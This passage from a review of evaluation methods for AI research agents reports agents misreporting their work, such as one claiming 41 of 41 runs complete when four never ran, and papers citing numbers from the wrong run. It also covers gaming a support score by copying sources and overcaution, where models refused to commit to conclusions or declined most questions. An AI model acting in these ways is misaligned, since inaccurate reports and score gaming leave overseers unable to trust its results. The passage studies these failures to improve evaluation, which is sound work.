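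| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 51.4% | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 64.0% | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 47.5% | 23 (18.9%) |

In the original audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, although their claim drift rates were 8% and 51%. The wider search found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable claims and mismatches in 35, and left 28 undecided. Missing evidence had hidden more mismatches in the other three systems than in XCIENTIST.

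XCIENTIST still did best after the wider search, but its developers ran the audit, and each system was judged on its own claims, which differed in number and content. Human reviewers re-examined 20 selected checks and changed six verdicts. Five unverifiable claims became supported after the reviewers recovered more records, and one confirmed mismatch had come from misreading the claim's scope.

Unverifiable claims still have to count somehow, or a system could improve its score by deleting its logs, much as an agent can lower some citation error rates by deleting citations. The combined rate removes that incentive, but it treats a lost log and a false conclusion as the same failure. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing D, U and N alongside every rate. Readers who saw only "100% drift" would probably conclude that every claim was wrong, but "0 mismatches, 16 unverifiable, 16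 claims" lets them know to ask for the missing records.

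## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

FabScore's label "result fabrication" can cover both a number that an agent made up and a real number that it reported for the wrong run. Telling the two apart requires a complete record of the agent's work, which few papers provide. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that requires every reported number to trace to a log entry, is an exception. Its public release in October 2026 includes the agents' working directories, with their code, logs and result files.

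### Nine agents, 135 papers and three gates

Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies, so there were no reference answers to grade against. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 studies without a time limit, producing 135 papers in total.

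A model drafted the grading criteria from the scientists' requirements, and the scientists edited them. The criteria form three gates. The integrity gate covers honesty about the work, such as whether the numbers trace to recorded outputs and the described method matches the code. The completeness gate covers the required files and sections, and the sufficiency gate covers the scientific standard the scientist had set. The agents' instructions stated all these conditions in advance.

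A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times. A paper met a criterion if at least three of the four gradings marked it as met, and it passed a gate only if it met every criterion in that gate. Twenty-one papers passed the integrity gate: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One paper passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate, so no paper passed all three.

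Requiring a paper to meet every integrity criterion is demanding. Papers had about 18 of these criteria on average, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of its integrity criteria, and 27% of its papers passed. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 of its papers would pass instead of 21, but the other six agents would still have none.

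Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. The benchmark's developers read the logs of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. Its completion check used the same script's list of runs, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

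Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped the judge's verdicts by type of criterion. Papers failed 52% of the criteria that compared the text with the code and 38% of those on tracing numbers. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine. Papers failed only about 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values or the use of outside code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also list test-set leakage among the rare failures, but the count in *Into the Unknown* includes 23 papers that used held-out data during development.

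### Real numbers from the wrong place

A failed criterion doesn't show whether the agent invented a number or mixed it up with another. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. For each number, the annotators saw its context in the paper and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
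|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were labeled "wrong source". The team had oversampled numbers that its automatic checker had certified, and weighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six were labeled "not found", but none has been proven to be invented. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

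The wrong-source numbers followed several patterns. In the examples below, a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045 as the proposed method's error | the standard deviation of a different run |
| Wrong model | 0.9992 as the proposed method's fidelity | the baseline's fidelity |
| Wrong aggregation | an error averaged over three seeds | one seed's error, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
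| Wrong condition | 0.144 as the error of a control | a different version of the model |
| Unrelated line | 1.57 as a multiplier for extra quantum gates | a step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | 0.1000 as an experimental result | a configuration setting |

Both annotators were on the research team, and only one labeled the whole sample. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labeled, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa had been 0.75 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the team's written rules. The second annotator had independently chosen the corrected label in all four cases. The first annotator also relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels. Five labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so the "traceable" group may still contain some misattributed numbers.

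The 18 papers also come from a single benchmark with long and complicated experiments. Simpler work may produce fewer such errors. In *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five agent-written papers based on two small experiments and the notes for one conference paper. The numbers were almost always right, and the remaining errors were conclusions broader than the experiments supported.

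### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker tries to find the result that a number in the paper refers to. It is an ordinary program, not a language model, so it gives the same verdict every time. It works in six steps:

1. Extract every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these words come from the row label, column heading and caption.
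2. Collect the numbers in the agent's result files, along with identifying words such as the name of each value and its file. Leave out code, notes and drafts of the paper, because a number that an agent only wrote down isn't evidence of an experiment.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported number at its printed precision. A percentage such as 8.04% also matches 0.0804.
4. Score how many words each matching entry shares with the paper.
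5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten decoys, which are values close to the reported number.
6. Label the number "certified", "unattributed" or "untraced".

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to a matching entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

Suppose the paper has nine distinct words around the number, the entry has five, and they share three. Together they contain 11 distinct words, so the score is 3 / √(11 × 9), or 0.30. An entry with a long, generic description gets a lower score because its extra words increase the denominator. The checker keeps the highest score among the matches. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, because summary results rarely come from there.

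The decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.8749, they range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If a decoy scores as high as the reported number, the surrounding words don't distinguish that number from nearby values. The checker certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. It labels an uncertified number untraced if the number has no match outside the bulk data, and unattributed otherwise.

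One paper in the sample reports that the entropy of part of a quantum system rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match, "half_chain_entropy_bits", has the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its score is 0.38, and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number.

Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result for one version of a model. This value matches 24 entries. The best match, a training setting, scores 0.11, so the checker leaves the number unattributed, though a score of 0.12 would have reached the threshold. The annotators agreed with both verdicts, labeling the entropy traceable and the 0.1000 "wrong source".

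The checker ignores whole numbers because most are counts, years or labels. It would therefore miss both of the judge's examples above, the 320 rounds of training reported as 400 and the nine repetitions reported as ten.

### What each method accepts

The team tested the checker on 211 labeled numbers, after excluding the 45 that were not claims. The team also tested a simple search for the value anywhere in the files and a model verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same instructions and evidence entries as the annotators.

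| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Shared words without decoys | 95 of 158 | 8 of 53 |
| Full checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Model verifier | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |

Searching for the value catches few errors. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in another, after weighting. The full checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). It certified half of the traceable numbers in the sample, but only about a third after weighting. The team had fixed the checker's thresholds before labeling anything, so it could not have tuned them to these labels.

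In this table, the decoys prevented only one wrong certification, along with 17 correct ones. They helped more in a test on numbers known to be wrong. The team shifted 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place. The checker certified 18.9% of these false values without decoys and only 1.3% with them. The shared words therefore provide most of the protection against misattributed numbers, while the decoys protect against invented ones.

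The model verifier found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source numbers. Its mistakes differed enough from the checker's to make the two useful together, although such disagreement makes it harder to measure a single error rate. Of 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. Of the numbers that only the model accepted, 80% were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

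### How many matches are coincidences

Four in five unsupported numbers were classed as real values from the wrong place, but some of these may have been invented. In the test with shifted numbers, a simple search matched about 88% of them to something in the files, even though the team had made them up. An invented number could therefore easily be labeled "wrong source".

The paper that reported a multiplier of 1.57 may be a case of this, since the agent could have copied the figure from a line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds, but a coincidence seems more likely. It is much better evidence of a mix-up when a baseline's fidelity is reported as the proposed method's. The annotators did discount some coincidental matches, since at least three of the six "not found" numbers matched an entry somewhere.

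Leaving out bulk data gives a fairer comparison. About 72% of the shifted numbers still had a match, compared with 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 91%. The unsupported numbers thus occurred in the files more often than chance would explain. If an invented number has a 72% chance of matching something, and x is the share of unsupported numbers that really came from the files, then

x + 0.72(1 − x) = 0.91,

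which makes x about two thirds. This is a rough estimate from 53 numbers, and it assumes that agents invent numbers resembling the shifted ones. Misattribution would still be the more common error, but by a smaller margin than "four in five" suggests.

### Why "not certified" doesn't mean "false"

The checker certified about 23% of the numbers in the papers, after weighting. Annotators found that 57% of the uncertified numbers in one part of the sample were traceable, and 72% in the other, so treating every uncertified number as false would be wrong in most cases.

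Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify:

- In 13 cases, the checker found the correct entry but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and therefore many unrelated words.
- In six cases, a decoy scored as high as the real number because the files contained many similar results with similar names.
- In 18 cases, a different entry scored highest, often a log line or a value with a generic name.

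A correct number may be missing from the result files. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) found that agents revising a paper often calculate new values from the raw data. Almost all of these values were correct, but a search of stored results rejects any value that no file contains. The same search can accept a wrong number that is close to a stored value.

Comparisons between agents also need caution, because the checker may match some agents' numbers more easily than others'. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on 99 of the 135 papers; most of the others had files too large to process. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The team concluded that the two OpenAI agents' numbers were more traceable, not just easier to match, because in the labeled sample the checker had certified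 about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined.

The sampling undermines this argument because the team drew about 40% of the labeled numbers from certified ones, which makes the results for different agents look more alike. A checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers could not certify 76% of Astra's numbers, even if all of them were traceable. It must find a much larger share in Astra's papers, perhaps because the names in Astra's result files are closer to the wording of its papers. So some of the gap between agents probably reflects how easy their numbers are to match.

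Claude Opus 5.5's papers met about as many of the judge's integrity criteria as Sol's did, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus's papers. The judge had two or three criteria per paper on tracing numbers, so it may have checked only headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with figures, and the agent had calculated others while writing and never saved them. The researchers treat the idea that only the headline numbers are well supported as a hypothesis.

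### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the most passing papers. To test how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, including five of the six that Astra had passed.

Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by open models, so Astra's preference for its own papers is less likely to explain the ranking. Claude was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers the difference between companies could easily be due to chance.

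Changing the judge affects the number of passes far more than it affects the ranking. On average, Claude marked 5.4 percentage points fewer of a paper's integrity criteria as failed, or about one criterion in 18. Because a single failed criterion fails a paper, this doubled the number of passes. If Claude judged all 135 papers as it judged these 30, about 50 would pass instead of 21. This projection is rough because the team chose the 30 papers to include a few from every agent and left out those with very large files.

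Claude's count might also change if it graded the papers again. It graded 26 of the 30 only once, while Astra's verdicts combined four gradings. In a separate test on 52 papers, the benchmark's developers found that Claude reached the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 69% of papers, compared with 87% for Astra. They chose Astra as the benchmark's judge partly because it was more consistent, though consistency does not guarantee that its verdicts are correct.

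Nobody has yet established which judge is more accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people review the 438 criteria on which the two disagreed. The benchmark's developers compared Astra's verdicts with the scientists' opinions of some papers, but they asked the scientists about scientific merit, such as whether a paper had met its goal, not whether its numbers matched the logs.

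## Why a fully supported report can be a poor synthesis

A more accurate judge could determine whether a paper's numbers match its logs, but not whether its conclusion makes good use of the evidence. Literature reports have the same problem. Even a perfect verifier could pass every claim in a report that would mislead anyone who relied on it, because support is checked one claim at a time. The quality of a synthesis depends on how well the report selects, weighs and combines the evidence into an overall conclusion.

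The argument has two premises:

1. A faithfulness score depends only on the claims in a report, the evidence assigned to each one, and the verifier that compares them.
2. The quality of a synthesis also depends on the evidence the report leaves out, the relations between its sources, and the weight it gives to each source.

Therefore, two reports with the same score can differ greatly in quality.

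Premise 1 follows from the definitions of these scores, and it fits Goo and colleagues' finding that support verdicts did not track whether conclusions were correct. An example shows why premise 2 holds. A report that accurately describes the only two trials of a drug is a good synthesis. If five larger trials already existed and the agent ignored them, the same report would be a poor synthesis, but its text, citations and score would not change.

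The argument shows that a score can't replace a judgment of quality, but not how often score and quality differ in practice, since a careful agent may do well on both.

### Seven trials and two reports

Suppose researchers have run seven trials of an imaginary sleeping pill and measured the improvement over placebo on the same scale.

| Number of trials | People in each trial | Effect |
|---|---|---|
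| 2 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 |

Weighting each trial by its size gives an average effect of

(2 × 50 × 0.50 + 5 × 400 × 0) / (2 × 50 + 5 × 400) = 50 / 2,100 ≈ 0.02.

Report A reads: "A placebo-controlled trial found that the pill had an effect of 0.50 [1], and a second trial found the same effect [2]." Both claims match their sources, so the report scores 100%.

Report B reads: "Taken together, the seven trials show almost no effect [1–7]." This is the correct overall result, but no single passage states it. Two passages report a clear benefit, and each of the other five describes only its own trial. A checker that compares the sentence with one passage at a time will flag all seven citations. If Report B also described each trial in a separate, correctly cited sentence, seven of its 14 claim-citation pairs would pass, for a score of 50%.

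Anyone choosing between the reports by score would pick Report A, which suggests the pill works. Report A contains no false statements, but it misleads readers because they will assume that the two trials represent the evidence on the pill.

### What support checks miss

When a report omits something, the verifier has no sentence to check. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An expert noticed that none of the syntheses mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, a central point in the debate about where the plume's air originates.

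Judge models are bad at noticing omissions even when they have the full source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) showed judges a transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of the clinical note, one with an error. They measured how often each judge scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Depending on the judge's design, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

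Selective citation, in which the omissions favor one side, doesn't require intent to deceive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an early document that supports a claim can lead an agent to search for similar ones, open more of them and stop before it finds counterevidence. They gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, with each document scored from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it). The average score of the first two documents it read differed by 0.58 depending on which side came first. Ordinary search results are rarely sorted so neatly, so this shows how much the order can matter rather than how much it usually does. *DeepTRACE*'s measure of one-sidedness would catch selective citation only when an answer leaves out one side entirely.

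A report can also include all the studies but give them the wrong weight. One common mistake is vote counting, in which a reviewer counts how many studies found significant results for a hypothesis, how many found significant results against it, and how many found nothing significant. Becker (2008), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, recounts a 1980 result by Hedges and Olkin that vote counting can lead to worse decisions as evidence accumulates. Suppose a drug works, but each trial is so small that it has only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. A reviewer who requires a majority of significant results will conclude that the drug works 22% of the time with three trials, 10% with nine, and less than 2% with 25. *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024) therefore advises against vote counting and recommends pooling the results statistically.

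Counting papers can mislead in other ways. One of the syntheses in Al Kalbani and colleagues' study described the Spanish plume as warm and moist, as do several of the 102 articles, but the paper that first described the mechanism defined the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several papers may also analyze the same group of patients, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting them as independent evidence. If the two papers Report A cites studied the same 50 people, the second would add almost no evidence. An agent's log doesn't help much in finding such mistakes because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the agent weighted conflicting evidence.

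A claim that is broader than its source is a borderline case, because a strict verifier should reject it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways of broadening a finding: dropping a quantity or a specific group, changing a past result to the present tense, and turning a description into advice, such as changing "OCD patients benefit from CBT" to "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients". Summaries by the models they tested, none newer than early 2025, were nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain such broad conclusions. A verifier can miss these changes if the cited passage is loosely worded and the study's limits appear elsewhere.

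A related error is to combine findings that nobody has tested together. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) quotes a report that recommends three techniques for reducing the computation a large model needs and says that using all three will keep the model fast. The sources show that each technique can help in some settings, but not that their benefits add up. As with comparisons, splitting the sentence into separate claims could hide the problem.

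A fully supported report can also omit conflicts between its sources. Some rat studies report that ANP, a hormone from the heart, stimulates renin, an enzyme from the kidneys, while others report that it inhibits renin. A report could describe both sets of studies accurately, several pages apart, without mentioning that they disagree. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, tested how eight models classified groups of research abstracts. The models labeled 35% of substantive conflicts, which nothing in the abstracts could reconcile, as apparent conflicts, which differences in study conditions could explain. They labeled 30% of apparent conflicts as no conflict.

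Models can also be too cautious about conflicts. The sentence "Some studies found stimulation and others found inhibition" would pass almost any support check, but it is unhelpful if one side has much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues' substantive conflicts included only cases in which reviewers considered one conclusion clearly better supported, for example by a randomized trial. Even when told that the evidence conflicted and how to handle it, no model reached the reviewers' conclusion in more than 34% of cases. An automated analysis attributed 69% of the failures to models refusing to commit to a conclusion. The reviewers relied on abstracts, so some of this caution may have been reasonable.

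Finally, an agent can score well by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the score R as

R = sₐ + ρ(s꜀ − sₐ),

where sₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, s꜀ is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that are copied. In one collection of answers with human labels, 87.8% of the models' own sentences were supported, compared with 98.1% of copied ones. At those rates, a model could raise its score from 87.8% to 98.1% by copying everything, without becoming any better at writing supported sentences.

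When Pham and colleagues trained a model to maximize this score, it learned to give short answers copied largely from the sources. The score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied words rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the answers contained fewer of the expected facts. Penalizing copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Copied text can also mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes summaries in which a copied sentence beginning with a word like "but" follows the wrong sentence, so readers infer a connection that isn't in the source.

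### Checking a conclusion against all its sources

Giving the verifier all the cited passages at once could remove the false alarm about Report B, but Report A would still score 100%. Citation recall in ALCE already does this for single sentences, and Goo and colleagues propose extending their own method to the full body of cited evidence. In the sleeping pill example, the seven passages contain the size and result of every trial, so a verifier that could do the arithmetic and allowed weighting by trial size would pass Report B. It would also pass Report A, whose two sources agree with each other.

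Singha Roy and colleagues built such a checker, SmoothScore. It extracts a report's main conclusions and sends two agents through all the documents the report cites. One looks for evidence supporting each conclusion, and the other for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then compares the evidence and rates the conclusion from 1 to 5. A high rating means the conclusion is "smoothed", that is, stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

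In reports from seven systems on four benchmarks, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or higher, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. For Gemini's deep research agent, the share was 85% or more on every benchmark. These rates are rough because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or higher. People find these judgments difficult too, since two annotators gave the same score to 58% of the claims they both rated.

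Part of the problem was that the agents had not read most of their sources. OpenAI's Luna model opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or higher fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

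### Adding claims about the whole literature

Another reply is that evaluators could add the missing claims to the list. Report A, for example, implies that no larger trials contradict its two sources. If an evaluator listed and checked that claim, Report A would lose its perfect score.

Evaluators can also list the facts that a good report should contain and check for each one, instead of asking openly what is missing. Fox and colleagues tried two versions of this method on clinical notes. One detected 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes, while the other detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, but judges without such a list did not flag those notes reliably more often than complete ones.

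Fox and colleagues could draw up their lists from the transcript of each consultation, but a literature has no transcript, so somebody has to decide which sources matter. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) starts from a known set of relevant sources and multiplies a report's faithfulness by the share of those sources it cites. Report A would score 1 × 2/7, or 0.29. But an agent can raise this score by citing almost everything. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' study, Claude Code cited all 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth, but also 61 that mentioned it only in passing.

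Huang and colleagues propose checking claims against the wider literature, because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. But in their study, even specialists often misjudged whether the wider literature supported a claim, and an evaluator may be unable to find the relevant literature. Five AI search tools together named only 57 of Al Kalbani and colleagues' 102 articles. One of the tools, Codex, named 82 with a university library login, up from 42 without it.

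Xiao and colleagues suggest reporting a range when part of the evidence is out of reach. Suppose an agent knows that seven trials of the sleeping pill exist but can open only the two small ones, and that every effect must lie between −1 and 1. The average effect across the seven trials could then be as low as

2/7 × 0.50 + 5/7 × (−1) ≈ −0.57

or as high as

2/7 × 0.50 + 5/7 × 1 ≈ 0.86.

Readers would see from such a wide range that the two trials settle very little. Opening the other five would give an average of 0.14, because Xiao and colleagues weight every document equally by default. Their method allows other weights, but someone has to choose them, since even a complete list of trials doesn't determine how much each one should count.

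Xiao and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the average position of all available documents from the few an agent has read. When the agent had read two documents, the method's average error was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for averaging those two. However, a model that predicted every document's position before the search began had an error of 0.24, so nearly all of the improvement came from those predictions.

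If the evaluator adds claims about the literature, the score no longer depends only on what the report claims, so premise 1 no longer holds and the argument doesn't apply. With a complete list of these claims and sound rules for weighing the evidence, the score could come close to measuring synthesis quality, but the evaluator would then have done most of the work of writing the review.

| Failure | Does checking all cited passages together help? | Does adding claims about the literature help? |
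|---|---|---|
| Omission | no | yes, if the list includes the missing point |
| Selective citation | no, if the opposing sources are uncited | yes, if the evaluator finds them |
| Counting instead of weighing | only if the checker weighs the studies | only if the evaluator specifies the weights |
| Widened scope | yes, if a cited source states the limits | yes, including limits stated in uncited sources |
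| Missed conflict | yes, between cited sources | yes, including conflicts with uncited sources |
| Copying | no | partly, by showing what the copied text leaves out |

### Is support even necessary?

An evaluator could also accept the argument and treat support as necessary but not sufficient for a good synthesis, requiring support and assessing the synthesis separately. This would not fix any of the failures in the table, but it would keep people from reading a 100% support score as approval of the whole report.

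Whether support is necessary depends on how strictly the evaluator defines it. A sound conclusion doesn't have to follow from any single passage, as Report B shows, or follow with certainty from all the passages combined. The seven trials show what happened to 2,100 people. The conclusion that "the pill probably does little for similar patients" goes beyond that, but drawing conclusions about future patients is the main reason to run trials. Peters and Chin-Yee criticize models for generalizing too broadly, but they also call generalization an essential part of science when the evidence warrants it.

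*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a synthesis can generate new hypotheses by connecting separate bodies of work. Suppose some studies find that a compound lowers the level of a protein, and others find that the protein worsens a disease. A report could usefully propose testing the compound against the disease, even if no source mentions both. A judge instructed to accept only what a source directly supports or trivially entails would reject that proposal.

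A more reasonable standard would require support for the facts behind an inference and a conclusion worded no more strongly than those facts justify. The report should also make clear that the inference is its own. This standard would allow "The compound may be worth testing" but not "The compound treats the disease." Support in this broader sense is still necessary, but checking it means judging an argument as well as comparing a sentence with a passage.

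Stricter sourcing rules may discourage useful inferences. Al Kalbani and colleagues required AI tools to give a source and page number for every claim and prohibited outside knowledge. The tools could label a statement as an inference across articles, but the researchers did not define the label. They concluded that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. They partly blamed their own instructions, which penalized unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretations. However, they did not test looser instructions, which might not have produced more insight. Their two expert reviewers also disagreed about how insightful the syntheses were, with one rating Claude's 4.2 out of 5 and the other 2.5.

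## Measuring the quality of a synthesis

A report can get a high support score while accurately describing the wrong studies, so evaluators have developed other measures. They count how many key facts a report contains, ask experts to rate it, compare its conclusion with one that experts wrote, or change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. Besides the report and its cited sources, these measures require a reference text, an expert judgment, or control over which documents the system reads.

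### Coverage of key facts

A nugget is a fact that a good answer should contain. An evaluator compiles a list of nuggets, usually from an expert's text on the same subject. Nugget coverage is the share of them that appear in the report. For the sleeping pill with seven trials, the nuggets might be that two small trials found a benefit, that five large ones found no effect, and that the pooled effect is close to zero. Report A, which described only the two small trials, would cover one of the three nuggets despite its perfect support score.

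*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the "related work" sections of 63 computer science papers. Each system received a paper's abstract and had to write the section using only earlier papers from the repository arXiv. A model extracted the nuggets from the paper's original section. The benchmark has seven measures in three groups.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
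|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | Organization | how often a judge model finds the section at least as well organized as the human one |
| | Nugget coverage | share of the key facts that appear |
| Retrieval quality | Relevance rate | how relevant the cited papers are |
| | Reference coverage | share of the human section's important references that the system found |
| | Document importance | median citation count of the sources, relative to the human section's |
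| Verifiability | Citation precision | share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence |
| | Claim coverage | share of sentences whose claims all have support from sources cited there or in a neighboring sentence |

The systems included OpenAI's deep research agent, several search agents, and DeepScholar-ref, a pipeline that Patel and colleagues built themselves.

| System | Nugget coverage | Reference coverage | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
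|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 39.2% | 18.7% | 39.9% | 13.8% |
| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 30.7% | 13.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 | 38.4% | 16.7% | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 18.1% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| DeepScholar-ref with Llama 4 | 24.1% | 10.3% | 67.4% | 85.1% |

OpenAI's agent covered the most key facts but tied for the lowest claim coverage of the 14 systems. The Gemini version of DeepScholar-ref had the highest claim coverage but left out two thirds of the key facts. Its claim coverage was above the 85% that Patel and colleagues estimated by hand for a small sample of human-written sections.

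Across all 14 systems, the correlation between nugget coverage and claim coverage is only about 0.16, but the sample is too small to show that the two are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, and leaving out OpenAI's agent raises the correlation to 0.45. Nugget coverage also has a correlation of about 0.48 with citation precision. A system that is strong on verifiability may well be strong on coverage too, but these results are not enough to assume so.

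Better search solves only part of the problem. When Patel and colleagues gave the Claude version of DeepScholar-ref all the important references from the human-written section, its nugget coverage rose from 31% to 53%. Its citation precision was 94% and its claim coverage 83%, so it wrote well-supported sentences about the right papers but still missed almost half of the key facts.

Combining the seven measures into one number hides these differences. OpenAI's agent had the best overall score, a geometric mean of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the Gemini version of DeepScholar-ref. The agent leads only because of document importance, on which it scored 0.124 and DeepScholar-ref scored 0.006. Without that measure, DeepScholar-ref would lead by 0.53 to 0.36. A reader would choose between them based on whether citing famous papers matters more than supporting the sentences.

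The human section scores 100% on nugget coverage by construction, but another expert might have emphasized different facts, so a missing nugget isn't always a flaw. The choice of important references is even less certain, since Patel and colleagues' model missed about half of those that human annotators considered important. A nugget also counts no matter how the report uses it, so a report could mention all seven sleeping pill trials and the pooled effect, recommend the pill anyway, and still have full coverage.

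In November 2025, Patel and colleagues repeated the test on 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas, including physics and economics, with two versions each of DeepScholar-ref and the search agent. The versions with o3 again covered more nuggets than those with Llama 4, and reference coverage stayed low. But DeepScholar-ref now had higher claim coverage with o3 than with Llama 4, the reverse of the June result, so the apparent trade-off between coverage and support may depend on the set of papers.

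### Expert ratings

A rubric is a list of criteria with a scale for each. It can cover qualities that a list of facts can't, such as whether a report weighs its sources sensibly. Checking claims individually can miss these qualities, and even *DEER*, which extracts claims from the whole report, checks them one at a time.

Al Kalbani and colleagues asked two experts to rate AI-written syntheses of the 102 articles on the Spanish plume without knowing which tool had written each one. One expert was the lead author of the published review used as the benchmark, and the other specialized in severe storms. Such reviewers can recognize plausible errors, and the complete list of articles lets them notice omissions. But the first reviewer may have preferred syntheses that resembled his own review.

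In a separate test of one part of the reviewers' judgment, the tools had to sort the articles by whether they discussed the plume in depth or mentioned it in passing, a classification taken from the published review. All three tools recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also labeled 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A tool that treats most articles as important has a poor basis for weighing them. A support check would not reveal this problem, because a sentence about a minor article can match that article perfectly.

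Judge models can apply a rubric much more cheaply, but the criteria they judge well may not be the ones that matter. Patel and colleagues' judge rated the organization of the OpenAI agent's sections as good as or better than that of the human-written ones in 86% of comparisons. In a small check, human annotators also tended to prefer the organization of machine-written sections. However, the OpenAI agent's sections contained only 39% of the nuggets.

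### Comparison with systematic reviews

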